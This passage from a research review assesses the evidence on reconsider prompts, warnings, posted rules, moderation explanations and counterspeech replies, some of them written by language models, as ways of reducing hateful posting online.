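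The drop in submissions on Reddit may be the most important difference from Twitter's trial, where the total number of replies held steady. Twitter's prompt always let people post anyway, but some of Reddit's rules did not. Blocking a post may be fine when it lacks a question mark, but it would be much harder to defend when the block depends on a hate classifier that is wrong most of the time.

### Warnings while people type

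Both systems respond to what one person has written. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) instead built ConvoWizard, a browser extension that predicts when a conversation on ChangeMyView is about to turn nasty and warns people before they join in.

ConvoWizard is a browser extension that uses a model trained on comments ChangeMyView's moderators removed for incivility. When someone presses "reply", the model uses the conversation so far to estimate the risk that the next comment will be uncivil. If the risk is above 0.55, the extension shows a red box warning that the conversation is tense. The extension then scores the draft every five seconds. The box for the draft turns red if the reply seems likely to raise the tension, and green if it seems likely to calm a tense conversation.

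In the first phase, 47 people used ConvoWizard for a month and answered a survey. More than half (54%) said it had kept them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false alarms were a common problem, and one complained that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Almost half wanted more explanation of its judgments, since the warnings didn't show which words to change.

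The second phase was a small randomised experiment that 14 people completed. Each time a participant began replying under a new ChangeMyView post, ConvoWizard was randomly set to show or hide its warnings there. The researchers then formed 334 pairs of replies, each pair written by the same person in conversations with a similar level of risk.

In risky conversations, people spent 9% longer on a reply with the warnings than without them, an average of 190 seconds compared with 174. They also asked more questions and wrote somewhat more formally. The risk score tended to rise as people wrote without the warnings and fall as they wrote with them, though both trends were very weak.

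Chang and colleagues saw the extra time as a sign that people were responding to the warnings, because the increase was statistically significant only in risky conversations. But people spent 9% longer on replies in risky conversations and 7% longer in calm ones, and with so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show whether conversations stayed civil, which is the result that matters most. Participants were volunteers with a history of commenting on a forum for polite debate, and the researchers excluded accounts that looked like they might be trolls. ConvoWizard may help people who already want to avoid fights, but we can't infer from this study how it would affect people who enjoy them.

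*Key to Kindness* (2024) tested a similar idea in a phone keyboard, which could in principle work in any app. The researchers varied whether the toxicity warning appeared during typing or on sending, and how much effort it took to get past it. Neither timing nor effort alone had a detectable effect on how much people toned down their messages. The two interacted, but effort didn't matter when the warning appeared during typing. This gives designers little reason to make such warnings especially hard to get past.

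### Messages shown before anyone has written anything

A much simpler option is to show everyone the same message when they open the site. This needs no classifier and avoids wrongly accusing anyone, but the message can't be timed to appear when someone is about to post an insult.

Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, compared seven such messages. They recruited 4,081 people in the United States and showed them 14 posts each in an imitation of Facebook's newsfeed. Before entering, people in seven of the eight groups read a paragraph of advice. Depending on the group, it asked them to consider:

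- what other people would do
- what other people would approve of
- what they themselves thought was morally right
- whether negative emotions were driving them
- what was rational
- how others would see things
- their own reputation

The control group read nothing. A separate panel had rated each post's harmfulness from 0 to 10. The researchers then counted how often participants reacted to, commented on or shared each post.

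None of the messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful ones, the researchers' model predicts that people in the control group would engage with 1.15 out of ten, compared with 1.14 for people asked to consider what others would do. For the most harmless posts, the same message raised engagement from 1.65 to 2.77 out of ten.

This pattern could easily be mistaken for success, because the planned test was whether each message changed the relationship between harmfulness and engagement, and four of the messages did. With the message about what others would do, people favoured harmless posts more strongly than the control group did, but only because they clicked on more harmless posts, while giving harmful ones as much attention as before.

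Engagement is also an odd measure of civility, because commenting "this is racist" under a harmful post counts the same as sharing it approvingly. Celadin and colleagues found that people who had been asked to think about their reputation wrote more substantial and coherent comments on harmful posts, though this analysis was exploratory. The experiment provides better evidence about how people react to hateful posts than about whether they write their own.

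Other general messages have had mixed results. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, reminding people to stay civil didn't reduce toxicity, but toxicity was already low. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) found that encouraging people to be curious led them to ask more questions and write less toxic text, without lowering engagement. Asking people to do something specific may work better than asking them to behave well, but testing this would take an experiment that compares the two.

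### Suggestions from a language model

Language models can generate an explanation of what is wrong with a draft, along with a better version. This could solve two of the problems above: Twitter's prompt gave no explanation, and Reddit's rules could only catch fixed patterns.

D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with GPT-4.1 in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*. They wanted people to show intellectual humility, meaning to acknowledge the limits of what they know, which is a more demanding goal than avoiding insults. A comment such as "I don't like it, but as a negotiating tactic it can be effective" counts as humble because it takes the other side seriously.

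Participants discussed abortion, climate change or immigration on an imitation of Reddit, where AI bots replied to them. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 classified each comment before it appeared. Humble comments appeared immediately. Writers of neutral or arrogant comments received personal feedback and a suggested rewrite, and could then post the original, the suggestion or something in between.

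The researchers scored comments as −1 for arrogant, 0 for neutral and 1 for humble. The feedback raised the average score by about 0.25, equivalent to one in four comments moving up one point. People who received feedback posted about as many comments as those who didn't. Their ratings of their own humility didn't change.

That effect is large compared with Twitter's, but the two are hard to compare because people could post GPT-4.1's suggestion word for word, and GPT-4.1 also scored the result. Some of the increase may therefore reflect only the model's tendency to score its own writing highly. The researchers saved people's original drafts, and those written after receiving feedback would be a better guide to whether people had learned anything.

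The classifier wasn't very accurate either. It labelled about 40% of the humble comments and about 40% of the arrogant ones as neutral. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that such errors make their estimate conservative, because they pull scores towards the middle. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but not if the model is biased towards its own phrasing.

The final analysis covers 355 of the 513 people who enrolled. The others didn't finish, failed attention checks or wrote too few comments. Many participants whose bots were arrogant ended the conversation because they found it too toxic. The treatment and control groups were still similar in size at the end (175 and 180 people), which is mildly reassuring, but the people who left might have responded to feedback differently than those who stayed.

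Neutral comments also triggered feedback, so 170 of the 175 people in the treatment group received it at least once. They were being paid and knew they were talking to bots. On a real site, people who had written an ordinary comment might quickly get tired of automated advice to be humbler. A version that responded only to hateful drafts would interrupt far fewer people, but it would need a better classifier and a much larger trial.

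### Who uses these prompts in 2026

In their 2021 paper, Katsaros and colleagues listed Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok as platforms that had recently adopted some way of asking people to reconsider. It's hard to establish how many still do this in 2026, because companies announce a new safety feature in a blog post but rarely announce when they change its threshold, limit it to certain users or switch it off.

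Twitter was already planning to rely less on prompts that everyone sees. A senior product manager told Twitter's blog that the company was moving towards personal settings that let people avoid offensive content. These settings protect readers without asking writers to change anything.

Reddit is putting more effort into automatic enforcement. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an AI tool that Reddit had tried in around 700 communities by August and was about to offer to more. Moderators choose which of their rules it enforces and whether it sends an offending post to a queue, filters it or removes it, but none of these actions prompts the author to reconsider.

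Smaller sites that use Perspective API to trigger their prompts will need a different classifier when the service closes at the end of the year. The new classifier will flag different posts, so even sites that have already tested their prompts will have to choose a new threshold and check the results again.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using machine learning to extend Post Guidance to rules such as "Be kind", which keywords can't capture. With a language model, moderators could tell people what was wrong with a hateful draft before it appeared. They would also have to decide whether to let people post the draft anyway. If they didn't, the software would sometimes block people who had done nothing wrong, because the rule is so vague.

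## Do warnings and reminders of the rules reduce hate, and for how long?

A reconsider prompt interrupts a single draft, and usually nothing happens to people who send it anyway. With a warning, someone tells a user that they may lose their account if they keep posting hate. In a 2020 experiment on Twitter, a single warning reduced the share of tweets containing hateful terms by about 10% over the following week, but the researchers found no effect over a month.

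### Why a threat might work

Criminologists call this deterrence. A threat can deter people only if they notice it, understand it, and believe that they are likely to be punished and would lose something they care about. Some researchers add that people must see the punishment as legitimate, because otherwise they won't feel ashamed of it.

Seeing others punished can also deter people, but social media followers often don't realise that a platform has suspended someone unless they are told. In the experiment in *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) therefore told people that an account they followed had been suspended and that theirs could be too.

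### Warning the followers of suspended accounts

To make the threat believable, the researchers needed people who used hateful language and followed someone Twitter had just suspended. They found them in four steps:

1. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 recent tweets containing at least one word from a dictionary of hateful terms. These came from 38,444 accounts.
2. They kept the 5,754 accounts opened that year, expecting Twitter to suspend newer accounts more often, and saved their lists of followers.
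3. They waited two weeks, during which Twitter suspended 59 of the accounts.
4. Among the followers of these accounts, they looked for people who had used a listed term in at least 3% of their tweets over a month.

This left 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive one of six warnings or to a control group that received nothing, with about 620 people in each group.

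The researchers sent the warnings as public tweets from accounts they had created, each with around 100 followers. Each warning named the suspended account and said the sender suspected it had been suspended for hateful language. The researchers varied the rest of the text to make the penalty seem more or less severe, credible or legitimate. One version mentioned a temporary suspension, and another mentioned the permanent loss of posts, friends and followers.

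Before the experiment, an average of 7% of these people's tweets contained a listed term. In the week after the warnings, the share was 0.7 percentage points lower among people who were warned than in the control group. For someone who tweets eight times a day, that is a drop from about 3.9 such tweets a week to 3.5.

The share of a person's tweets that are hateful can be misleading, because it also falls when they post more harmless tweets, and it can't be calculated for anyone who tweeted nothing in a given week.

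It's also hard to tell when the effect ended. Yildirim and colleagues measured tweets over the first week and over the whole month. If the warnings cut hateful tweets by 10% in the first week and did nothing afterwards, hateful tweets over the month would fall by only about 2.5%, which this experiment was too small to detect. So the effect could have lasted somewhat longer than a week.

The effect may have faded because the threat was mostly empty. Twitter suspended only about 1% of the accounts the researchers tracked in step 3, and those were new accounts, whereas the people warned had been on Twitter for an average of six years. Most of those who carried on as before probably faced no consequences.

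Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the effect might last longer if warnings were repeated. But people responded less and less to Twitter's reconsider prompts as they saw more of them, and the same could happen with warnings.

The researchers also expected a warning from Twitter itself, or from an account with more followers, to work better than one from an obscure stranger. They found no sign in any test that their warnings made people more hateful, but acknowledged that an official warning might provoke a backlash. An official warning would also publicise the suspension, which is unfair to anyone Twitter suspended by mistake. They proposed testing a version that leaves out the suspended person's name.

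### Is a polite warning better?

According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), the most politely worded warning reduced hateful language by 15% to 20%. It included the words "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension. However, the evidence that polite wording makes warnings more effective is weak.

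Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the more legitimate, credible or costly version of each message would work better than the weaker version. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The groups were too small to reliably detect differences between the warnings. The share of hateful tweets varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If it varied as much after the warnings, the difference between two groups of 620 people would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which is more than the average effect of 0.7 points. A polite warning that worked twice as well as the average one would reduce the share by only 0.7 points more, so the experiment would probably miss the difference. Adjusting for people's earlier tweets makes the estimates more precise, but probably not by enough.

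The largest of the six measured effects is also likely to be an overestimate. Even if all six warnings worked equally well, one would show the largest effect by chance, and that measurement would tend to be too high. A new trial comparing only the polite warning with a blunt one would be a much better test. It should also recruit a wider range of people, because 1,889 of the participants in this trial (44%) followed the same suspended account.

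The experiment counted a tweet as hateful if it contained even one word in a dictionary taken from earlier research on racist harassment. It therefore measured hateful vocabulary, which is closer to hate speech than what a general toxicity score measures, but not the same thing. Like many classifiers, the dictionary can't tell quoted or reclaimed slurs from abuse, and it misses coded hate.

Yildirim and colleagues argue that wrongly counted tweets make an effect harder to find, so their estimate should understate the effect. This holds if the warnings did not change those tweets. But if users disguised their slurs after a warning, as some disguised swear words after Twitter's reconsider prompt, the dictionary would find less hate even if the tweets were just as hateful. People could check for this by reading a sample of tweets from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

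### Posting the rules above a discussion

Moderators can also remind everyone of the rules without accusing anyone. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) tested this on r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, software randomly chose which new discussions had the rules pinned to the top. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions, with 18,264 comments from first-time commenters.

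The message, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed people and then listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, memes and abuse. It also mentioned that the community had 1,200 moderators. A reader could take this as friendly guidance or as an implied threat that they would be caught if they broke the rules.

Without the rules, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with them. Posting the rules raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by an average of 70%, so complaints that strict rules scare people away seem to be wrong, at least here. Together, the two effects imply roughly the following:

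| | Rules not posted | Rules posted |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer comments | 100 | 170 |
| Allowed to stay | 52 | 104 |
| Removed | 48 | 66 |

A smaller share of comments broke the rules, but Matias points out that moderators may still have had more rule-breaking comments to remove. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the community thought twice as much allowed discussion was worth any extra work for its volunteer moderators.

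The moderators chose not to be told which discussions displayed the rules, so they couldn't have favoured one group when deciding what to remove. But the trial can't show whether posting the rules made people more careful or attracted newcomers who already were. The results also cover every kind of removed comment, so a fall in jokes would look the same as a fall in abuse. And because the rules stayed at the top of the page, the trial doesn't show whether newcomers behaved better in later discussions without them.

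### A welcome screen on Nextdoor

Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, tested a reminder that contained no threat. When a post on Nextdoor attracted 70 comments, the site invited its author to start a group on the topic. The experiment randomized whether people joining the group first saw a one-time page with four short guidelines for a respectful conversation.

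The researchers measured the results in three ways, and the measures disagree:

| Measure | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that members reported | 0.33% | 0.72% |
| Comments that human readers judged civil | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| Comments that human readers judged uncivil | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Average score for moral language | 0.036 | 0.034 |

Reports fell by more than half, which is the result Grüning and Katsaros mention when they summarise the trial in their 2026 paper. Yet people who read 2,000 of the comments found slightly fewer civil ones in the groups with guidelines. The difference in uncivil comments was not statistically significant. The moral language score, which a computer calculates from word lists, rose by a trivial amount.

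Kim and colleagues conclude that the guidelines had a small positive effect. I put more weight on the human readers than on the reports, because the readers judged the comments directly, while a report also depends on whether someone chooses to complain. People who have just read a page about tolerance might put up with more from their neighbours. But the readers saw comments from only 100 groups, and from a different month than the reports.

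Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that members reported 0.2% of all group comments, which is lower than the figure for either half of the trial. The percentages must cover different sets of comments, or one of them is wrong. Also, because the trial randomly assigned whole groups, a bitter quarrel in one group could shift the result more than a test that treats every comment separately would suggest.

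*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* found no reduction in toxicity from civility reminders, but it has a similar weakness. The researchers randomly assigned people to six Reddit communities created for the study, and only two of these emphasised civility. A few argumentative people in either of those two could hide a modest improvement.

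### Explaining the rule after someone breaks it

Many people seem not to know the rules they break. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people Twitter had recently required to delete a tweet for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. A quarter said Twitter had no rules about appropriate behaviour or that they weren't sure whether it did. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate.

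This makes explanation look promising, and most of the observational evidence is favourable. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who had a post removed by moderators were less likely to have another removed if they had received an explanation. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) used a survey and found that people who received explanations were also more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

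But moderators choose whose removals to explain. If they explain them to people who made honest mistakes but silently remove trolls' posts, explanations will appear to work even if nobody reads them.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It analysed 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and found that people were more likely to comply, and less likely to stop posting, after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator. This may be because bots are less annoying than people, or because moderators leave the easy cases to bots, such as badly formatted titles, which people will usually fix whoever points them out.

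"Compliance" here also requires little. A person counts as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor had an unusually large share of later posts removed. This includes someone who made one careless mistake and then carried on as usual.

Their most relevant finding for hate is that detailed explanations, which were associated with less resistance in routine cases, could backfire after serious violations. Messages with a prosocial or emotional appeal did better in those cases. They tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The finding would be worth testing in a randomised trial before any moderator shortened their explanations because of it.

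Randomised evidence does exist. In an earlier experiment on Facebook by some of the same researchers as the Twitter survey, chance decided who received a follow-up message after Facebook removed one of their posts. The message stressed that Facebook's procedures were fair, and people who received it were less likely to break the rules again. The experiment covered rule-breaking in general, so it doesn't tell us how people who had posted hate responded. (Notices that accompany the removal itself are a separate matter.)

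### Fear of punishment or a sense of fairness?

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the consequences before breaking a rule. The main alternative, procedural justice, holds that people follow rules more willingly when they think an authority treats them fairly. They want a chance to give their side, consistent decisions, respect, and some sign that the authority cares about their interests. On this view, a platform could reduce hate by explaining its decisions better, even to people who disagree with them.

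The Twitter survey supports this only slightly. Within 90 days, 22% of respondents broke the rules again. Those who felt fairly treated did so less often, but the correlation was weak. Someone whose sense of fairness was one standard deviation above average would reoffend perhaps 19% or 20% of the time. Perceived fairness and past violations together explained just 3% of the variation in reoffending, and past violations were the better predictor.

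Even this small link may not be causal. People who already intend to post the same thing again have reason to call the process unfair. Also, only 5.6% of the people Twitter invited started the survey, and those with the most contempt for the platform may have ignored it.

The warning experiment doesn't settle why warnings work either. If they worked through fear of punishment, the two messages stressing the consequences of suspension should have done well, but they appeared to be the least effective, and neither had a statistically significant effect on its own. The polite message did best, which fits the procedural justice explanation. But both results come from the same small groups, so they are weak evidence at most.

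Yildirim and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the warnings made people think about their language without frightening them. A fourth is that people behaved better because a stranger had noticed them. The control group received no message, so the experiment can't show whether the threat mattered or whether any attention, such as a rebuke from an ordinary user, would have had the same effect. Adding a group that received a polite message about hateful language, with no mention of suspension, would have helped test this.

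Each of these explanations could be right about some people. In the survey, 18.5% said they had been defending themselves or someone else, and one in ten said they had lost their temper. Only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone, which is surely too low, since few people would admit that to Twitter. A clearer rule might help the third of respondents who thought their tweet was acceptable, but it would do little for someone who knew the rule and posted anyway. The threat of suspension is more relevant to that person, if Twitter carries it out.

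## Do replies that object to hate change the people who posted it?

Most people who object to hate online can't threaten a penalty and just reply that the post is wrong or hurtful. In two trials with about 3,500 people in total, one such reply from a stranger led a few more people in every hundred to delete a hateful tweet. It's much less certain that a reply makes people post less hate afterwards.

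Most of these trials are about hate speech specifically, because the researchers looked for racist or sectarian posts and usually checked them by hand before replying.

### Does it matter who objects?

For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) searched Twitter in 2015 for users who had aimed the n-word at someone else. He kept only white men and people who gave no clue to their identity, and excluded anyone who used offensive terms in less than 3% of their tweets or seemed to be joking with friends. He randomly divided the remaining 242 people into five groups of about 50.

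The control group received nothing. The other four groups received the same reply, which said "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment, but from different accounts. Each account had a cartoon picture of a white man or a black man, and either a handful of followers or about 500, which Munger had bought.

Only the white man with 500 followers had a statistically significant effect. Compared with the control group, the people he rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months there was no significant difference.

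The monthly figure makes the effect look more durable than it was, because it includes the first week. The reduction works out to 1.8 uses per person in the first week and 3.3 over the whole month, so more than half of it came in the first seven days. After that, it was only about 0.07 a day.

Munger also assumed that people who disappeared from Twitter had stopped using the slur, which makes the rebukes look more effective in groups that lost more people. Nine of the 50 people in the successful group dropped out, compared with two of the 48 whom the black man with many followers had rebuked. When Munger assumed instead that the missing people hadn't changed, the estimates were only slightly smaller.

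He concluded that a rebuke works when it comes from someone who is both influential and a member of the poster's own group. But he compared each sender with the control group, and a significant result for one sender but not another doesn't show that their effects differ. With 50 people in each experimental group, the apparent difference could be due to chance.

The same caution applies to his most alarming result. Among the 84 people who showed their real name or face, those rebuked by the black man with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. With about 17 people per group, one or two very angry men could have produced the increase.

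Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, ran a larger trial on Arabic Twitter in February 2018. They found 957 people who had used slurs against Shia Muslims and replied to most of them from an account named Mohammed Ahmed. Some replies appealed to a shared Arab identity and others to a shared religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from prominent figures. A fifth type of reply mentioned no identity, and a control group got no reply.

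The religious message with an endorsement was the only one with a significant effect:

| Days after the reply | Anti-Shia tweets per person, compared with control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.4 to −0.5 |
| 2–7 | −1.6 | −2.8 to −0.5 |
| 8–14 | −2.8 | −4.4 to −1.2 |
| 15–30 | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 |

This is a very large effect. The average person had written 10.6 anti-Shia tweets in the month before, and the control group's count then rose by about three. The figures in the table add up to nearly 12 fewer tweets, so people who might have written about 14 wrote about two. By comparison, the suspension warnings that Yildirim and colleagues sent cut hateful tweets by about 10% for a week.

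Part of the effect may come from chance differences between the groups. Siegel and Badaan measured the change in each person's tweets, and on the first day this group's average fell by 0.93. But the whole sample averaged only 0.78 the day before, so this group must have started higher than the others, and some of its fall would be regression to the mean. Regression can't explain all of the fall, because an analysis that adjusted for earlier tweets still implies a reduction of between a half and three quarters.

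The anti-Shia share of these people's tweets also fell, so they weren't just tweeting less. I would still want the trial repeated before relying on a result this big, because it came from only one of the five messages, sent to roughly 160 people.

Siegel and Badaan found no significant effect in the first two weeks among people in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. They suggested that criticism on Twitter may not be enough to stop people who live with sectarian violence, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The small sample seems the better explanation, because the estimate for these countries in the last two weeks of the month was 6.2 fewer tweets, almost the same as for everyone, but with a much wider margin of error.

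### Does it matter what the reply says?

Two trials by overlapping teams used neutral-looking accounts and varied the message instead. In the first, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, replied to English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic and religious minorities. They did this between November 2020 and January 2021, and were able to follow 1,350 people for four weeks. They tested three kinds of reply:

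- **Empathy:** for example, that "it really hurts" African Americans to see such language
- **Warning:** a reminder that the person's friends and family can see the tweet
- **Humour:** a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting"

People who got the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete their tweet, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 points. The effects of humour and warnings were generally smaller, and none was significant.

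A year later, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, tested three ways of making people consider the target's feelings, along with a plain message of disapproval. The analysis covers 2,102 people, most of them probably in the United States. These are the shares who deleted their xenophobic tweet within four weeks (the figures for the three perspective messages are conversions from the published estimates):

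| Reply | People | Deleted the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 632 | 5.1% |
| "You shouldn't use language like this" | 377 | 6.6% |
| Imagine belonging to this group and reading your tweet | 337 | about 8.3% |
| My friend from this group gets tweets like this, and they hurt | 399 | about 8.3% |
| Remember the last time someone attacked you on Twitter | 357 | about 9.5% |

Taken together, the three perspective messages raised the deletion rate from 5.1% to 8.7%, an increase of 3.6 points (95% interval about 1 to 6 points). A volunteer who wrote such replies could expect about one extra deletion for every 28 replies.

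The answers that posters write back are less encouraging. Gennaro and colleagues received 418 answers, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the attack or attacked the account that had replied. About 30% of Munger's subjects answered him, some with more of the same slur. But some people delete a tweet without saying so, so the answers probably understate the effect of a reply.

### Deleting a post, posting less hate and posting less

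Summaries of this research often say that empathy "reduces hate speech", which combines three different outcomes. The two trials found the following, compared with their control groups:

| Outcome over four weeks | Empathy message (Hangartner and colleagues) | Perspective messages (Gennaro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original tweet | 8.4 points more likely | 3.6 points more likely |
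| Later xenophobic tweets | 1.3 fewer per person (interval: 2.7 fewer to 0.1 more) | 0.3% of tweets instead of 0.6% (not significant) |
| All later tweets | 92 fewer per person (interval: about 2 to 181 fewer) | No clear change |

Deletion is the best-supported of the three. Fewer people see a tweet once it's deleted, but we can't tell from the deletion why the person removed it. They might feel ashamed, or might only want to get rid of an embarrassing exchange. More than nine in ten people in the second trial left their tweet up after a perspective message.

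The evidence that these replies reduce later hate is weaker. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* reports that people posted "around one-third fewer" racist or xenophobic comments after an empathy message. This is the reduction of 1.3 tweets in the table, and its confidence interval includes zero.

These people also sent 92 fewer tweets overall, so they may just have used Twitter less. If so, the xenophobic share of their tweets would stay the same, and Hangartner and colleagues found no significant change in it. The researchers had planned to test this share and added the separate counts later.

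Targets see fewer attacks whether a reply makes people stop posting hate or drives them off the site, but driving them off also removes their harmless posts. Hangartner and colleagues asked future researchers to look for this chilling effect. Gennaro and colleagues did so in their larger trial and found little sign of it.

In that trial, the xenophobic share of people's later tweets was half as large after a perspective message, but xenophobic tweets were so rare that the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, a later tweet counted as xenophobic only if it contained a term from the researchers' dictionary and Perspective API gave it at least a 50% probability of severe toxicity, so someone who switched to politely worded hate would seem to have improved.

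Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes for each of three messages, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the individual effects of empathy was significant at the usual 5% level, although the effect on deletion came very close. They did find an effect of empathy when they tested four outcomes together. The effect on deletion is more convincing in light of the later trial, where it remained significant after correction.

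### When the people posting hate have nothing to fear

Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, analysed an experiment in which replies had no effect on the people who received them. An organisation in an authoritarian country, which they don't name for fear of reprisals, ran the experiment. It identified 391 accounts that had harassed opposition figures and their supporters on Twitter. Much of this harassment questioned people's loyalty to the country, so only some of it would be hate speech in the sense used here.

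The organisation reported harassing posts to Twitter and then replied publicly, condemning the posts, mentioning the report and expressing support for the victim. In other cases, it reported the posts but sent the victim a message of support privately. A control group received neither.

The public replies had no detectable effect on how often people harassed their victims or how toxic their language was. Twitter responded that the reported posts were not harassment, and all the accounts stayed active. Many may have been fake accounts run for the government. Appeals to empathy are unlikely to move people who are paid to harass someone, and the harassers could also see that Twitter had not acted on the report.

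The public replies may have harmed the people they were meant to help. Victims who received public support seemed to post slightly less, and their followers engaged less with their posts, perhaps because the followers feared becoming targets too. Victims who received a private message seemed to post slightly more. Both effects on posting were small and neither was significant on its own, but the difference between public and private support was significant. An organisation working under such a government should probably first write to ask the victim whether they want anyone to reply.

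### Replies written by software

People can't answer every hateful post, so researchers have tried having software do it. According to Schirch and colleagues, Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) ran a Reddit bot that detected and answered aggressive comments. Its replies pointed out the community's norms, appealed to ideals of civility or expressed empathy. All three types of reply reduced verbal aggression compared with a control group, and the message about norms worked best. The study tested the effect on aggressive language, not hate speech specifically.

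Language models can write a different reply to each post. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 such replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. On tweets with at least ten views, the replies reduced engagement by more than 20%. This could limit how far a hateful tweet spreads, but it is an effect on readers, and the person who posted the tweet may not change.

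Replies tailored to a particular post may backfire, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024). Bär and colleagues had a language model base each reply on the content of the toxic message, to test whether tailored replies persuade the post's author better than a stock phrase does.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it measured how good people thought the replies were, not what people who had posted toxic content did after receiving them. The researchers gave language models information about the user, the conversation and the community's norms, and compared the resulting replies with generic ones.

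Both findings could be right. An outside reader may admire a reply that rebuts a post point by point, while the person who wrote the post sees it as an invitation to argue. A reply that draws on someone's profile could also feel like surveillance. The models have improved a lot since Bär and colleagues' experiment, but better writing won't necessarily solve either problem.

*Echoes of Norms* (2026) also studies chatbots that answer hate, but it looks at how they influence bystanders. In a new field experiment, researchers would need to send tailored and stock replies to people who post hate, send nothing to a control group, and then count what people in each group write.

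Full automation would also bring back the problem of false flags. Hangartner, Gennaro and their colleagues used software to sort tweets, then read them before replying. If a bot replied to every flagged post and only 29% of the flags were right, as in the second section's example, it would publicly rebuke more than two innocent people for each person who had posted hate. We can't learn from the trials how those innocent people would react, because the researchers tried to exclude them.

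### Why rankings of messages are unreliable

As with the six suspension warnings, one message in these trials will come out ahead by luck even if all of them work equally well, so coming first isn't enough reason to recommend it to volunteers. If each of the four replies in Gennaro and colleagues' trial raised deletions by 3 percentage points, then with about 370 people in each group, the best would typically appear to have raised them by about 4.5 points and the worst by about 1.5.

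The estimates ranged from 4.4 points for the message about remembering an attack on oneself to 1.5 for plain disapproval. Gennaro and colleagues report that none of the differences between the four messages was significant, so the trial gives almost no reason to think that any one of them works better than another.

They had also predicted that the message about a hurt friend would work best, partly because a similar message had done so in the 2021 paper. It did about as well as one of the other two perspective messages and slightly worse than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two replies with deletion rates of 8% and 10%, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group, more than the whole trial had.

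Results from different studies also conflict. Empathy did best on Twitter in 2021, but on Reddit it had a smaller effect than a reminder of the norms. Warnings about suspension had a significant effect, but warnings that friends and family were watching did not. Each study tests only one or a few examples of a strategy, so even if an animal meme telling someone to stop tweeting doesn't work, a good joke might.

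*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years and found yet another ranking. Hate and toxicity were lowest after replies that simply stated an opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extremist groups were involved.

That study has far more data than the trials, but nobody assigned the replies at random. People may state a calm opinion in discussions that are already calm, and resort to sarcasm when they have given up on persuading anyone. The researchers compared similar discussions to reduce this problem, but could match them only on what they had measured.

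Schirch and colleagues found "scant evidence" for any of the 25 strategies in their review. Some have no direct test at all, and for others the cited research measured something quite different from the later behaviour of people who post hate:

| Strategy | Main evidence in the review |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with part of the post | None |
| Posting calming or breathing content | Research on wellbeing programmes, not on replies to hate |
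| Paraphrasing the person's point | Mostly research on offline conversation |
| Encouraging the person to seek help | A study of clicks on adverts shown to people searching for violent content |
| Inviting others to object, or backing up someone who has | One observational study of German Twitter, covering both |
| Saying that a stereotype applies to people in every group | One study in which people rated AI-written replies |

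In another study they cite, former extremists wrote personal messages to people at risk of committing violence. Offers of help received an answer 92% of the time, compared with 15% for messages about the consequences of the recipient's actions. This is useful to someone who wants to start a conversation, but an answer doesn't show that the person's behaviour changed. Nearly half of the answers Gennaro and colleagues received were hostile.

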